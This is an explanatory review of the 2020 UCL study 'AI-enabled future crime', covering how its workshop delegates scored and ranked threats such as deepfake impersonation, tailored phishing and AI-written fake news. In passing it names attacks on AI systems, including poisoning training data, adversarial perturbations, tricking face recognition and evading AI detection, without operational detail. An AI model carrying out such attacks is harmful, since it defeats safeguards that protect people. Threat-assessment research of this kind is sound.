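# How the 2020 study "AI-enabled future crime" ranked its threats

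## What was the study, and how were the crimes and the experts chosen?

*AI-enabled future crime* is a threat assessment by four researchers, Caldwell, Andrews, Tanay and Griffin, published in the journal *Crime Science* in August 2020. They set out to list the crimes that artificial intelligence might make possible or easier, and to rank them by the threat each poses. The ranking is based on the judgement of 31 people from universities, companies, police and government, who attended a two-day workshop in February 2019 that the researchers ran with the Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London (UCL). Small groups of delegates rated each crime on four scales: the harm it would do, the criminal's profit, how feasible it is and how hard it is to defeat. Audio and video impersonation, the use of faked voices and faces to pass as someone else, ranked highest.

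The delegates were judging crimes that mostly had not happened yet, so the ranking depends heavily on which crimes they were given and who they were. The authors published less about both than a reader might want.

### The funder and the "crime harvest"

The Dawes Centre, which is supported by a charity, funded the study through a research grant. The charity appears as "Dawes Foundation" in the paper's funding line, but its registered name is the Dawes Trust, according to the Charity Commission's page *The Dawes Trust*. Christopher John Dawes, who died in 1999, created it in his will to support "the fighting of crime", according to the Dawes Trust's *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2025). Webster, in *charitable trust funding in the justice sector*, says the Trust played a key part in establishing the Centre and puts its total funding between 2011 and 2026 at more than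 £28 million. The trustees planned to wind the charity up in 2026, and their last commitments include two payments to the Centre totalling £250,000.

The Centre is part of UCL's Jill Dando Institute of Crime Science, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Shane D. Johnson* profile lists Johnson as its director. The Centre studies how changes in technology, society or the environment could make new crime possible, according to Greatrix's *AI enabled future crime*, a blog post from UCL's Policy Impact Unit. The AI study was the first in a planned series on emerging technologies.

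Looking ahead is meant to prevent a "crime harvest", the wave of offences that follows when a new product or service reaches the public before anyone has thought about how criminals could use it. Ekblom, a Home Office researcher writing in the winter of 2001–02, credited the term to Ken Pease in *Future Imperfect* and gave mobile phones as an example. Their designers ignored crime, offenders took advantage, and people then tried to add security to phones already in use. Ekblom thought it was worst to react after a harvest, better to spot a new trick early and spread the alert, and best to anticipate it. Bowers and Johnson, in *Facing the Future of Crime*, also argue that offenders exploit weaknesses faster than governments can legislate. Britain, for example, brought in security legislation for devices such as smart speakers and doorbells only in 2023, when they were already on sale.

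Ekblom also noted that forecasts from past trends can predict more of a familiar crime but miss the kind that arises when somebody spots a new opportunity. To anticipate those crimes, analysts have to "think thief". False alarms also waste resources. Anyone who imagines crimes systematically will soon have more than the police can prepare for, which is a reason to rank them.

### Scope, and two earlier surveys

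Delegates looked up to 15 years ahead, to about 2034, with some discussion of what might come later. They defined "crime" broadly. "AI-enabled future crime" assumed that the law would adapt, so an act did not have to be illegal in 2019 to qualify. For example, manipulating YouTube recommendations to steer viewers towards propaganda counted, although the paper describes it as often lawful. Terrorism also counted. Delegates had to discuss countermeasures to judge how hard a crime would be to stop, but designing them was not a goal.

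Two earlier surveys cited in the study took different approaches. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, also started from a two-day workshop, held in Oxford in February 2017. They considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and divided the threats into digital, physical and political security. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable. The participant list leans towards universities, research institutes and AI laboratories, including OpenAI and DeepMind, and shows no one affiliated with a police force or government department.

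King, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, reviewed the academic literature and documented their method. In October 2017 they searched five databases for work on AI and crime. Most of the results were about AI for policing, so they ran a separate search for each area of crime in Archbold, the core practitioner's handbook of criminal law in the United Kingdom. They found material on five areas, including fraud, sexual offences and financial crime, and nothing significant on nine others. They then kept acts that were plausible with existing technology, had AI as an essential factor and were already crimes under domestic law.

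A scored workshop can rank threats, which a literature review cannot. King and colleagues could show that published research supports a threat, but not that it is worse than another. A workshop can also consider ideas that nobody has yet written a paper about, which is useful when a literature search finds nothing in nine areas of crime. Its results are harder to trace, however, because another team could rerun King and colleagues' searches but not the two days at UCL. The workshop's looser scope also let in crimes that King and colleagues' rules would probably exclude. "Snake oil", the sale of bogus products under the name of AI, needs no working AI, and "AI-enabled future crime" concedes that it is arguably not a use of AI for crime.

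### From loose examples to a list of crimes

Andrews, Tanay and Griffin carried out the preparatory review. They collected real and predicted examples of AI and crime intersecting from research papers, news, fiction and popular culture, using the last two as a guide to what people were anxious about. Fiction was a defensible source because the study looked 15 years ahead and real cases were scarce. By March 2025, according to *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, the organisers of another British workshop could build their programme on concrete cases, including fraudulent bank transfers through deepfake video. But fiction favours vivid crimes over dull ones, and the authors do not indicate which examples came from it.

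"AI-enabled future crime" sorted its examples by how AI related to the crime. "Defeat to AI" covered attacks on AI systems, such as getting into a phone protected by face recognition. "AI to prevent crime" covered uses like spotting fraudulent trades, and "AI to commit crime" covered offenders' use of AI, such as blackmail with a deepfake video. An example could fit more than one category. Crime prevention is relevant to a collection of threats because criminals may try to evade any protective system, and "evading AI detection" was among the crimes that the delegates scored.

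The reviewers also gave each example one or more of twelve loose tags. Some named a technology (robotics, autonomous vehicles, biometrics, cryptography and automated software). Others named a technique or a weakness: fake content, automated snooping, anomaly detection, "precognition" (presumably the prediction of behaviour) and adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input that make a trained system give the wrong answer. The last two were "AI blowback", which the paper doesn't define, and "Computer Science not AI", which suggests that the reviewers collected examples broadly.

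From these headings the team arrived, by refining and merging, at four themes for the workshop:

- patterns and predictions;
- fake content;
- snooping, biometrics and beating AI;
- autonomy, meaning vehicles, robots and software.

The organisers made the sorted examples available to the delegates as PowerPoint slides. They also drew up the starting list of crimes for scoring, and the groups could add others as they went along.

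It is unclear how the reviewers chose their examples, because they reported no search terms, no rule for including or leaving out a case, and no count of what they found. They also did not report which crimes the groups added. A crime's absence from the list is therefore not evidence that it is minor. For example, AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery has no entry of its own in the UCL study, though it was one of the concrete cases at the 2025 workshop.

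Accounts of the study differ on who supplied the crimes. Greatrix wrote that the experts "identified and ranked" them, and the authors' own abstract gives the workshop's task as cataloguing threats and then ranking them. Their description of the method is more exact: delegates rated crimes that the organising team had devised, plus any that the groups came up with. The difference matters. If 31 people had independently named deepfakes as a danger, that would be stronger evidence than 31 people rating deepfakes highly on a list that already contained them. (Greatrix also counts 20 crimes where the abstract has 18 categories; the authors describe 20 in their text.)

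The list of candidate crimes reflects the organisers' own research interests. It includes "tricking face recognition", and Andrews, Tanay and Griffin had written a 2019 paper on images that let several people pass a face check under one identity. The crime finished in the middle band despite their interest in the subject.

### The 31 delegates

The organisers invited people for their "interest and expertise in the theme". Fourteen were academics in security and crime science, computer science and public policy, from UCL, Bristol and Sheffield.

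Ten of the experts worked in the public sector. Some came from policing bodies, including the National Crime Agency, which pursues serious and organised crime, and the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. Others came from the Home Office, the National Cyber Security Centre, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence.

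The other seven came from the private sector, in AI technology, finance and retail. Their organisations included the face verification company iProov, the software company Synerise and a trade association, the British Retail Consortium. Three of the seven were from Poland. Most of the delegates were based in the UK.

This mix of delegates was better suited to judging crime than the Oxford workshop's, since nearly a third worked in the public sector, several of them for bodies that would have to deal with the offences. But none of the institutions named in the paper exists to represent individual victims, which could matter for a crime like AI-assisted stalking. Some delegates also had a commercial stake. iProov's business is telling real faces from fakes, so it gains if people take impersonation seriously. A few delegates could not have determined the result alone, but they worked in groups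 of four to six, where one well-informed person can have a lot of influence.

The paper does not give the delegates' names, how many people declined, or how much anyone needed to know about AI. A police officer and a machine learning researcher bring very different knowledge to the question of whether an attack is feasible, so the organisers gave every group a balance of academia, government and industry. Because each group gave one joint rating, the ratings don't show whether the professions disagreed. In *The Future of Biotechnology Crime*, Elgabry, Nesbeth and Johnson (2022) instead kept two groups separate, one of which consisted of traditional experts such as national security professionals. They ran parallel Delphi exercises, in which researchers question a panel of experts over several rounds. Keeping the groups separate makes it possible to see where they disagree.

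### Briefings before every round

The two days had five sessions. In the first, the organisers briefed the delegates on progress in AI and explained the groups' task. Each of the other four covered one theme and began with a briefing on the state of the technology and on possible crimes of that type, which the organisers had identified beforehand. The groups then placed the crimes on grids, using a simplified form of a ranking technique called a Q-sort. Some delegates also gave presentations.

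The authors published a condensed version of the briefings. In it they distinguish crimes in which AI is the tool, crimes in which an AI system is the target, and frauds in which AI is only the context, because the victim believes in a capability that does not exist or that the fraudster did not use. They also stress that digital crimes are easy to copy, share and sell, so a method developed once can serve many offenders. Delegates were later particularly concerned about crimes that work at scale, and typically rated severe harm to single individuals lower. They may well have held these views before they arrived, but no group scored the crimes without hearing the briefings, so there is no way to separate the delegates' prior opinions from the briefings' influence.

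The authors accept that current events, including anxieties about election interference, also shaped the discussions at least in part. During the workshop, news broke of an AI text generator that its creators considered too dangerous to release, which underlined for the authors how achievable AI-written fake news had become. Cockburn (2019) covered the story in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* on 15 February, which suggests that the workshop took place around mid-February.

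They also call the event a "sandpit", an established term in British research funding. EPSRC, the research council for engineering and the physical sciences, describes a sandpit on its *Sandpits* page as a five-day residential workshop where 20 to 30 people from different fields work intensively on a problem. The director, mentors and stakeholders who guide it cannot receive the research money, so they act as impartial referees. The UCL event was shorter, and the authors mention no independent referees. Andrews, Tanay and Griffin organised it and reviewed the literature, Griffin designed the Q-sort analysis, and Caldwell and Griffin wrote the paper. All four identified threats, ran the event and collated the ratings. They kept no systematic record of the discussions, and their reports of the delegates' views rely on their own impressions. The grids that the delegates filled in are therefore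 the main evidence that does not come from the organisers.

<!-- Note to editor: the comparison with the UCL press release (S3) is left out. The researcher's note says the tool barred UCL's own copy and said not to seek it elsewhere, and that use of this copy awaits your confirmation. Greatrix's blog post carries the comparison on who supplied the crimes instead. -->

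## How did the groups score each crime?

Each group recorded its judgements by placing sticky notes on four grids, one each for harm, criminal profit, achievability and defeatability. The organisers had chosen these dimensions while reviewing examples, because they thought each reflected a different aspect of a threat's seriousness.

### The four dimensions

| Dimension | What the groups judged | A high score means | Example |
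|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Damage to victims or society, including terror | Very damaging | One person's financial loss, or a loss of trust in public institutions |
| Criminal profit | How far the crime achieves the criminal's aim, whether money, terror, harm or damage to a reputation | Very rewarding | Large-scale blackmail scored high, because it can pay even if few victims give in |
| Achievability | How feasible the crime is. Does it need very expensive hardware, or access to classified information? | Easy to carry out | Poisoning an AI system's training data scored low, because trusted data sources are hard to alter |
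| Defeatability | How hard the crime is to prevent, detect or make unprofitable. Could a company like Google block it unnoticed, or would every computer user need a biometric scanner? | Hard to stop | Burglar bots, small robots that enter through a letterbox, scored low, because a letterbox cage stops them |

The name "defeatability" is misleading, because a high score means a crime is hard to defeat. All four grids had the worse end on the right, so a crime that was easy to stop belonged on the left.

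A crime's profit to the criminal can differ from the harm it does. A fraudster who only wants money may also ruin someone's reputation. But a terrorist aims to do damage, so any deaths count as both harm and profit.

It is also unclear whether "harm" means the suffering of each victim or the total across society. Delegates rated AI-assisted stalking low on harm. The authors explain that such crimes can be extremely damaging, but that each targets one person and the method offers no real way to reach many. That explanation makes sense only if the delegates were judging total damage, because stalking would have ranked much higher if they had judged how badly each victim suffers.

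The organisers told the groups to judge each dimension separately, because a crime can be easy to commit but unprofitable, or hard to stop but hard to achieve. The groups had to rate harm as if the crime had succeeded. Otherwise, a crime that was unlikely to succeed would lose points twice, once for being hard to achieve and again in its harm rating.

The delegates did not always judge harm and profit separately from achievability. They gave "evading AI detection" low ratings for harm and profit, and one explanation the authors give is that the delegates were not persuaded it was achievable. The crime was also poorly defined, so it is hard to know how much that doubt lowered its scores.

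### Filling a grid

Each grid had 16 squares in seven columns of one, two, three, four, three, two and one. Each sticky note described a crime in a short phrase, such as "AI snake oil". The groups started with empty grids and added notes as the briefings introduced crimes or as members thought of their own. They discussed each crime until they agreed where to place it, and the organisers encouraged them to rearrange earlier notes when they added new ones.

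A newly added crime can push others down. Suppose a group has placed four crimes on the right-hand side of its harm grid. It then hears about attacks that disrupt AI-controlled systems, such as those running a power network, and decides that these would be worse than any crime placed so far.

| Column | Places | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 1 | Driverless vehicles as weapons | Disrupting AI-controlled systems |
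| +2 | 2 | Military robots; market bombing | Driverless vehicles as weapons; military robots |
| +1 | 3 | Attack drones | Market bombing; attack drones |

The new crime takes the only place in the top column, and driverless vehicles move down to +2. Military robots and market bombing (an attempt to crash a financial market through trading) already fill the two places there, so the group has to move one of them down. It moves market bombing to +1, where there is room. Driverless vehicles and market bombing have each lost a point, although nobody in the group thinks either has become less harmful.

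### What the grid does to the ratings

After the workshop, the authors scored the columns from −3 on the left to +3 on the right. The grid is symmetric, so the 16 scores in a full grid have a mean of zero. Their squares add up to 2 × (1 × 9 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 1) = 40, which gives a variance of 40/16 = 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.58. Every full grid has this mean and spread, however the group arranges the crimes.

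A full grid therefore records only relative threat. A group must put one crime at −3 and one at +3 even if it considers all 16 catastrophic or all 16 trivial. Opinion research that uses such grids has the same limit. *Is the coastal future green, grey or hybrid?*, a study of flood risk management in the UK, notes that a negative value doesn't necessarily mean that a participant disagrees with a statement.

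The grid also hides how much the crimes varied on each dimension. Even if the 16 crimes varied enormously in harm and hardly at all in profit, the two grids would have the same spread. That matters because the authors later added harm and profit together.

An advantage of fixing the mean is that a gloomy group could not pull up the averages by rating everything highly. With full grids, each group had the same number of points to distribute.

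### More crimes than places

The final ranking has 18 categories, two more than a grid can hold. The groups also worked with narrower categories, some of which the authors later merged, such as "drone swarms" and "autonomous attack drones". The authors do not report how many crimes each group placed, or whether the grids carried over from one session to the next.

If each group kept the same four grids throughout, it could compare crimes from all four themes. But it would have had to leave out at least two of the 18 categories, and different groups may have left out different ones. On each dimension, the six groups' grids would have had room for only 96 of the 108 ratings needed to cover every category, so some averages would rest on fewer than six groups. Each group would also have had few places left for crimes that came up late.

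If the groups instead started new grids in each session, they compared each crime only with others on the same theme. A +3 would then mark a faked video as the worst of the fake content and a driverless vehicle as the worst of the autonomous machines. Averaging would treat the two as equals, although no group had compared them.

New grids would also have been mostly empty, because 18 categories split across four themes leaves only four or five per theme. The mean is fixed only when a grid is full. Six of the 16 places are right of centre, so a group with five crimes could have put them all at +1 or above. Even on a grid that carried over, a group that placed only ten crimes could have averaged anywhere from −1 to +1. Some scores would then reflect how grave a group thought the crimes were in general, and others only how the crimes compared with each other.

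The authors describe groups gradually filling and rearranging their grids, which fits a single set of grids better. Readers can't check this because the authors published none of the completed grids. The only grid in the paper is an illustration with made-up scores.

### A technique borrowed from the study of opinion

The grid comes from Q methodology, which William Stephenson introduced in 1935 and which is used to find the distinct viewpoints people hold on a subject. Brown (1993) describes the usual steps in *A Primer on Q Methodology*. The researcher collects statements people have made about a topic and selects a sample. Each participant sorts the sample on a grid, typically from "most disagree" to "most agree", and ideally explains the result in an interview. The researcher then correlates the participants' grids and uses factor analysis, a statistical method, to group people who sorted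 the statements in similar ways.

Brown illustrated this with 20 statements about Q methodology, taken from an online discussion. The example used ten sorts: Brown's own and nine that Brown composed to represent other positions. To compare two sorts, Brown took the difference D between each statement's two scores and calculated the correlation as r = 1 − ΣD²/132, where 132 is the sum of the squared scores in both sorts. For Brown and another participant in the discussion, ΣD² was 220, so r was −0.67, which is strong disagreement. The factor analysis of all ten sorts revealed three understandings of the method.

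The UCL workshop used the grid from Q methodology but not the rest of the method. Groups, not individuals, sorted the crimes, there were no follow-up interviews, and the authors averaged the grids instead of looking for viewpoints. Brown had complained about academic psychologists who similarly adopted the sorting but ignored its purpose. Departures from the standard procedure are common, though. *Methodological choices in applications of Q methodology*, a systematic review of articles published from 2015 to 2019, notes that researchers apply the method in increasingly varied ways as it becomes more popular.

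A more important difference is that people in an ordinary Q study express their own point of view, and Brown argues that validity is hardly an issue because there is no outside standard for judging it. But a group that rates a crime as easy to carry out is making a prediction, which can turn out to be wrong, so the UCL ratings need evidence of accuracy that an ordinary Q study doesn't.

The authors chose the technique because they considered it easier, quicker and more effective than putting every item in a single order, as groups could concentrate on the outliers and spend less time on unreliable comparisons in the middle. A strict ranking of 16 crimes requires ordering 120 pairs. The grid leaves 14 of those pairs tied, six of them among the four crimes in the middle column. This reduces the number of comparisons only modestly, but most of those it removes are among the hardest.

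Delegates also reported that the sorting helped them compare crimes. This supports the format, but people can like a method for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *Positive Reactions to a Q Sort for Personality Assessment*, Fluckinger and Brodke had 370 students complete the same personality questionnaire both as a Q-sort and with ordinary rating scales, and the students preferred the look of the Q-sort.

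### Does it matter that the grid forces a shape?

Researchers have long argued about whether to make people fit their answers into a distribution with a fixed shape. Brown considers the shape arbitrary and says it doesn't affect the later statistical analysis. Cottle and McKeown (1980), in *The Forced-Free Distinction in Q Technique*, tested this by arranging 45 statements in 16 differently shaped distributions, keeping the statements in the same order as far as possible. In the factor analysis, all 16 came out as the same viewpoint, even one that consisted almost entirely of two piles at opposite extremes.

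This result offers little reassurance about the UCL study. The 16 distributions had means from −1.7 to +1.7 and standard deviations from 1.75 to 4.00, but correlation ignores such differences, so they barely affected the factor analysis. The UCL study averaged the scores themselves, so the shape of the grid directly affected its results. A group that thought four crimes were equally and exceptionally harmful could have given all four a +3 on a free grid. On the UCL grid, the four could get at best one +3, two scores of +2 and one of +1.

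A free grid would have kept the gaps and ties that the groups saw between crimes. It would still have lost the groups' overall level of alarm, because the authors later rescaled each dimension to a mean of zero.

Other critics reject Q methodology altogether. Kampen and Tamás (2014), in *Overly ambitious*, concluded that it doesn't deliver the promised insight into subjectivity or deal adequately with threats to its validity. Brown, Danielson and van Exel (2014), in *Overly ambitious critics and the Medici Effect*, replied that the critique was full of errors and defended the forced distribution, among other things. The UCL researchers never claimed to map anyone's subjectivity, so most of this dispute has little bearing on their study.

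### Broad crimes and vague scales

The authors acknowledge that the crimes varied a lot in scale and specificity, which made them hard to compare. "Burglar bots" describes one kind of break-in, while "disrupting AI-controlled systems" includes power cuts, gridlocked traffic and failures in the food supply. The authors think the coarse columns reduced the problem somewhat. That is plausible for small differences, but a broad category's advantage may be worth more than one column.

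The top-ranked crime, audio and video impersonation, includes posing as someone's child on a video call to get money, talking one's way into a secure system by phone, and faking a video of a politician. A group could have had the politician video in mind when it rated harm and the phone call when it rated achievability. The category would then score highly on both, even if no single version of the crime was both very harmful and easy to carry out.

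The dimensions were also imprecise, and the authors accept that people could interpret them differently in different contexts. For example, they say the "profit" and "harm" of large-scale terrorism and embezzlement are not really comparable. A group still had to put both kinds of crime on the same grid, so it needed its own way to weigh terror against money. The paper doesn't indicate how the groups did this or whether their methods were similar.

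### Agreement within and between groups

Discussion can improve a rating, for example when one member knows that a proposed attack needs data criminals can't get and tells the others. But a single agreed placement doesn't show how much the members disagreed. Five people will put a crime in the centre column if they all consider it middling, but they might also put it there if two think it among the worst and three think it negligible. The organisers' impressions of the discussions can't replace a record of those individual views.

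The authors reported how much the groups differed on each crime as an interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the groups' ratings. They decided that six groups provided too little data for a more detailed analysis.

Brown's rule of thumb supports their caution. Under this rule, a correlation between two sorts is significant if it is at least 2 to 2.5 times 1/√N, where N is the number of items. For two full grids of the same 16 crimes, the threshold would be between 0.50 and 0.63, so moderate agreement between two groups would be hard to distinguish from chance.

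### The pull of the news

OpenAI's GPT-2 was the text generator that made headlines during the workshop. Cockburn reported that it could produce coherent text on a given subject or in a given style from a few paragraphs of input. Because such a program already existed, the groups had good reason to rate AI-written fake news as achievable.

OpenAI's fears about the program were weaker evidence of harm. When it released the full version that November, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" so far, though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat (Sophos, 2019). The delegates had heard the original warning but could not have known about this later statement.

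Crimes in the news did not always receive high ratings. The delegates linked AI-assisted stalking to a current news story about apps for enforcing social norms in repressive societies, including one that let men in Saudi Arabia track women, but still rated its harm low. Attack drones ranked in the middle band, although drone sightings had shut Gatwick Airport only two months earlier. The authors acknowledge that some of the concerns behind the ratings may prove "transient or parochial" within the 15 years the study covers.

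## How did the scores become one ranking?

"AI-enabled future crime" ranked the crimes using the six groups' grids, which were scored from −3 to +3 and copied into a spreadsheet. It then merged similar crimes, averaged the groups' scores, standardised each dimension, combined the four results into one score and sorted the crimes into eight levels. Each step involved a choice that could have changed a crime's rank.

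### Merging, averaging and standardising

"AI-enabled future crime" records the mean score for crimes that were merged, such as drone swarms and attack drones. It doesn't list the mergers or explain whether a group that had placed both notes counted once or twice. Suppose one group put drone swarms at +3 and attack drones at +1, and a second group placed only attack drones, at 0. Averaging the three notes gives 1.33, but averaging within each group first gives 1.

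They then averaged across the groups, which can hide disagreement between groups just as a joint placement can hide it within one.

To standardise a dimension, "AI-enabled future crime" rescaled the averages to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A crime with a harm score of +1 is therefore one standard deviation more harmful than the average crime on the list.

Standardising makes the dimensions comparable, but it removes a clue about how far the groups agreed. If all six groups had filled in a grid identically, the averages would have the same standard deviation as a single full grid, about 1.58. If they had filled it in at random, high and low scores would mostly have cancelled out, leaving a standard deviation of about 1.58/√6 = 0.65. Rescaling gives both sets of averages the same spread, so a dimension on which the groups hardly agreed can affect the ranking as much as one on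 which they agreed completely.

### Taking the smaller of two sums

The authors combined the standardised scores with this formula:

combined score = min(achievability + defeatability, harm + criminal profit)

"AI-enabled future crime" treats the sum of achievability and defeatability as the likelihood that criminals could carry out a crime successfully, and the sum of harm and profit as the crime's negative impact. Taking the smaller of the two sums picks out crimes that are both likely to succeed and damaging.

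Taking the minimum of the two sums works with standardised scores, which can be negative. Risk analysts often multiply likelihood by impact instead, but a crime with −2 on both sums would then get +4, the same as a crime with +2 on both.

The scores in this example are invented:

| Crime | Harm | Profit | Achievability | Defeatability | Harm + profit | Achievability + defeatability | Combined score | Sum of all four |
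|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 2.5 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The study's formula orders the crimes A, C, B, while adding all four scores orders them A, B, C. Crime B has the greatest impact but is hard to carry out, and its combined score would still be −1.0 if its harm score were 10. Crime C doesn't stand out on any dimension, but the formula ranks it above B because it has no serious weakness.

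Market bombing resembles crime B. The delegates rated its potential harm and profit high but its achievability low, because market behaviour is extremely difficult to simulate and entering large-scale trading is expensive. It ranked in the middle band.

Counting profit as part of impact is debatable, because a criminal's gain is a motive and arguably affects how likely someone is to attempt the crime more than how much damage it does. The study's "likelihood" covers only whether an attempt would succeed. If profit had counted toward likelihood instead, the impact of lucrative crimes that do moderate damage, such as phishing, would have depended only on their harm score.

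### Weights and trade-offs

The formula gives the two scores in each pair equal weight, so one standard deviation more profit makes up for one standard deviation less harm. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011), a study of composite measures such as university league tables, calls this kind of trade-off "compensatory". The UCL formula is compensatory only within each pair, so high profit can offset low harm but not low achievability.

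Experts can also choose the weights themselves. Paruolo and colleagues describe "budget allocation", in which each expert divides perhaps 100 tokens among the variables according to their importance. The UCL authors don't report asking the delegates how much each dimension should count.

Even with equal weights, the two sums may not have equal influence, because the variance of a sum of standardised scores depends on how its scores correlate (Beauducel and Kock, 2026, *Purely analytic composites*). For two scores, the variance is 2(1 + r), where r is their correlation.

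Harm and profit probably correlate strongly because their definitions overlap. Terror, for example, counts as both. The delegates rated data poisoning high on both and burglar bots low on both. Achievability and defeatability often diverged. Selling AI snake oil is easy to do but also easy to stop, while evading AI detection seemed hard to do but also hard to stop.

Suppose the correlation r is 0.8 for harm and profit and 0 for the other pair. The impact sum then has a standard deviation of 1.90 (variance 3.6), and the likelihood sum has a standard deviation of 1.41 (variance 2). A crime one standard deviation above average on both sums gets 1.90 for impact and 1.41 for likelihood, so likelihood, the lower score, determines its combined score. A crime one standard deviation below average on both gets -1.90 for impact and -1.41 for likelihood, so impact determines it. Likelihood would therefore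 tend to decide the order near the top of the ranking, and impact the order near the bottom. Dividing each sum by its own standard deviation first would have prevented this, but "AI-enabled future crime" doesn't describe such a step.

Adding all four scores would have been worse because harm and profit could have dominated the sum, as correlated scores do in an example by Paruolo and colleagues. In it, a university dean adds standardised scores for publications, teaching and administration. Teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, so each ends up almost three times as influential as publications.

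The authors acknowledge that it was unclear how to weight the dimensions, and describe their approach as "only broadly indicative".

### The full ranking

"AI-enabled future crime" groups the threats into levels rather than giving an exact order, to avoid false precision. The table below follows the order in the study's text and a description of its results chart in *Comparing the Relative Danger of AI-Aided Crimes*, a blog post by the IT company Argentum IT.

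| Band | Level | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | Audio and video impersonation |
| High | 7 | Driverless vehicles as weapons; tailored phishing |
| High | 6 | Disrupting AI-controlled systems; large-scale blackmail; AI-authored fake news |
| Medium | 5 | Military robots; snake oil; data poisoning; learning-based cyber attacks |
| Medium | 4 | Autonomous attack drones; online eviction; tricking face recognition; market bombing |
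| Low | 3 | Bias exploitation; burglar bots; evading AI detection |
| Low | 2 | AI-authored fake reviews; AI-assisted stalking |
| Low | 1 | Forgery |

The levels are symmetrical in size, which suggests that "AI-enabled future crime" fixed the number of crimes in each level instead of setting cut-off scores. If so, six crimes are of "high" concern only because the top three levels have six places, and the sixth and seventh crimes could have nearly the same score.

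### Why six crimes ranked high

The authors describe the ratings of the top six in words:

| Crime | Harm | Profit | Achievability | Defeatability (high = hard to stop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio and video impersonation | High | High, but the lowest of its four scores | High | High |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | Moderate | High | Low |
| Tailored phishing | Just above average | High | High | High |
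| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | High | High | Lower | High |
| Large-scale blackmail | Average | High | Relatively low | High |
| AI-authored fake news | Above average | Below average | Above average | Above average |

Only impersonation scored highly on everything, so almost any reasonable formula would have put it near the top. The other five each had at least one weaker score, which was always offset by the other score in its pair. Their places therefore depend much more on the choice to add the scores within each pair.

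**Audio and video impersonation** seemed hard to stop because fakes can spread through many uncontrolled channels. Researchers had had some success detecting them with software, but the authors doubted this would last. They thought changes in people's behaviour, such as a general distrust of video, might be the only effective defence. That distrust would also do harm by making genuine evidence easier to dismiss. Profit was its lowest score because fraud would probably work best against individuals rather than institutions, and the effect of fakes aimed at society was uncertain.

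**Driverless vehicles** ranked high because they were highly achievable, even though the delegates thought them relatively easy to defeat with the barriers and traffic restrictions that already protect against ordinary vehicles. One attacker could carry out several attacks or coordinate many vehicles at once without recruiting drivers. Ranking by the lowest of the four scores instead of the smaller sum would probably have put driverless vehicles much lower.

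The high achievability rating is surprising because fully driverless vehicles were not yet available. The authors also expected attackers to need more skill and organisation than with ordinary vehicles, since they would have to override safety systems. Attack drones also scored high on harm and could be stopped with physical barriers, yet they finished three levels lower. The paper doesn't describe the drones' profit or achievability, so it is unclear why they ranked lower.

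Tailored phishing combines two existing approaches. Criminals can research one target carefully, which takes time, or send a generic message to many people and expect few replies. AI could write a personal message for each target and vary the details to learn which versions work. Its harm score was only just above average because the aim is usually financial.

Disrupting AI-controlled systems scored lower on achievability because attackers typically need detailed knowledge of a system or access to it. But complex systems are hard to defend completely. Organisations often adopt AI for efficiency rather than robustness, and may not recognise that a system has become critical.

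**Large-scale blackmail** had a weak score in each pair. Blackmail is normally profitable only if the victim will pay more than the evidence cost to obtain. AI could reduce that cost by searching emails, browsing histories and social media for many people's secrets, or by fabricating the evidence. This requires a lot of data and a combination of AI techniques, which lowered the achievability score. Harm was average because the victims are mostly individuals, but their reluctance to come forward makes the crime hard to stop.

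**AI-authored fake news** could influence a vote or crowd out real reporting. It is hard to block technically, partly because the line between fake and real news is vague. "AI-enabled future crime" describes education as the most successful response so far, notably in Finland. The profit score was below average because fake news is difficult to make money from, except perhaps by manipulating markets.

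### The medium and low groups

Several crimes ranked medium would have a high impact but might not be feasible. Military robots could be very harmful and profitable if criminals got hold of them, but the delegates were largely guessing, because armies keep their capabilities secret. Learning-based cyber attacks could probe many systems for weaknesses at once. The delegates considered these attacks harmful and profitable too, but were less sure that criminals could carry them out.

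Snake oil had the opposite profile. It is potentially lucrative and extremely easy to carry out, since the product doesn't have to work, but buyers can protect themselves through education and due diligence. University College London's *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), the press release for the study, gives security screening and targeted advertising as examples of what a fraudster might sell.

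Online eviction means cutting people off from essential online services, for instance by forging activity that gets their accounts banned. The delegates thought it unlikely to be profitable by itself and worried more about its use alongside other crimes. Tricking face recognition scored below average on harm and profit because it would mostly enable small crimes.

Fake reviews and burglar bots were also in the low group because of their small scale. Bias exploitation, such as manipulating search rankings, was already widespread, though the authors expected AI to make it easier to carry out and harder to counter. Forgery came last for both impact and likelihood. AI could imitate a great painter's style in a digital image, but it could not produce a physical painting that would fool an auction house.

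Stalking was rated low for harm because each offence has a single victim. If the combined score is the lowest of a crime's ratings, a low harm rating limits it even when the crime is easy to commit and almost impossible to stop.

The argument about scale is open to question. The study's own briefing stressed that criminals can copy and sell digital methods, which would apply to stalking software too. Even if each stalker has only one victim, thousands of stalkers can use the same program. The Saudi tracking app that the delegates discussed, for example, was a single product available to many men.

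### 18 crimes or 20?

The paper's abstract and analysis both give the total as 18 crimes, but its text describes 20: six high, eight medium and six low. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Others have repeated both numbers. University College London and Argentum IT give 20, while Vice's *Experts Ranked AI-Enabled Future Crimes, From the Most Threatening to the Least* (2020) gives 18. The authors may have split two merged categories after writing the abstract, or miscounted.

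The number of categories affects the calculation because each dimension's mean and standard deviation depend on which crimes are included. If there were 20 categories, a 16-place grid must also have left out at least four rather than two.

### A chart for choosing where to intervene

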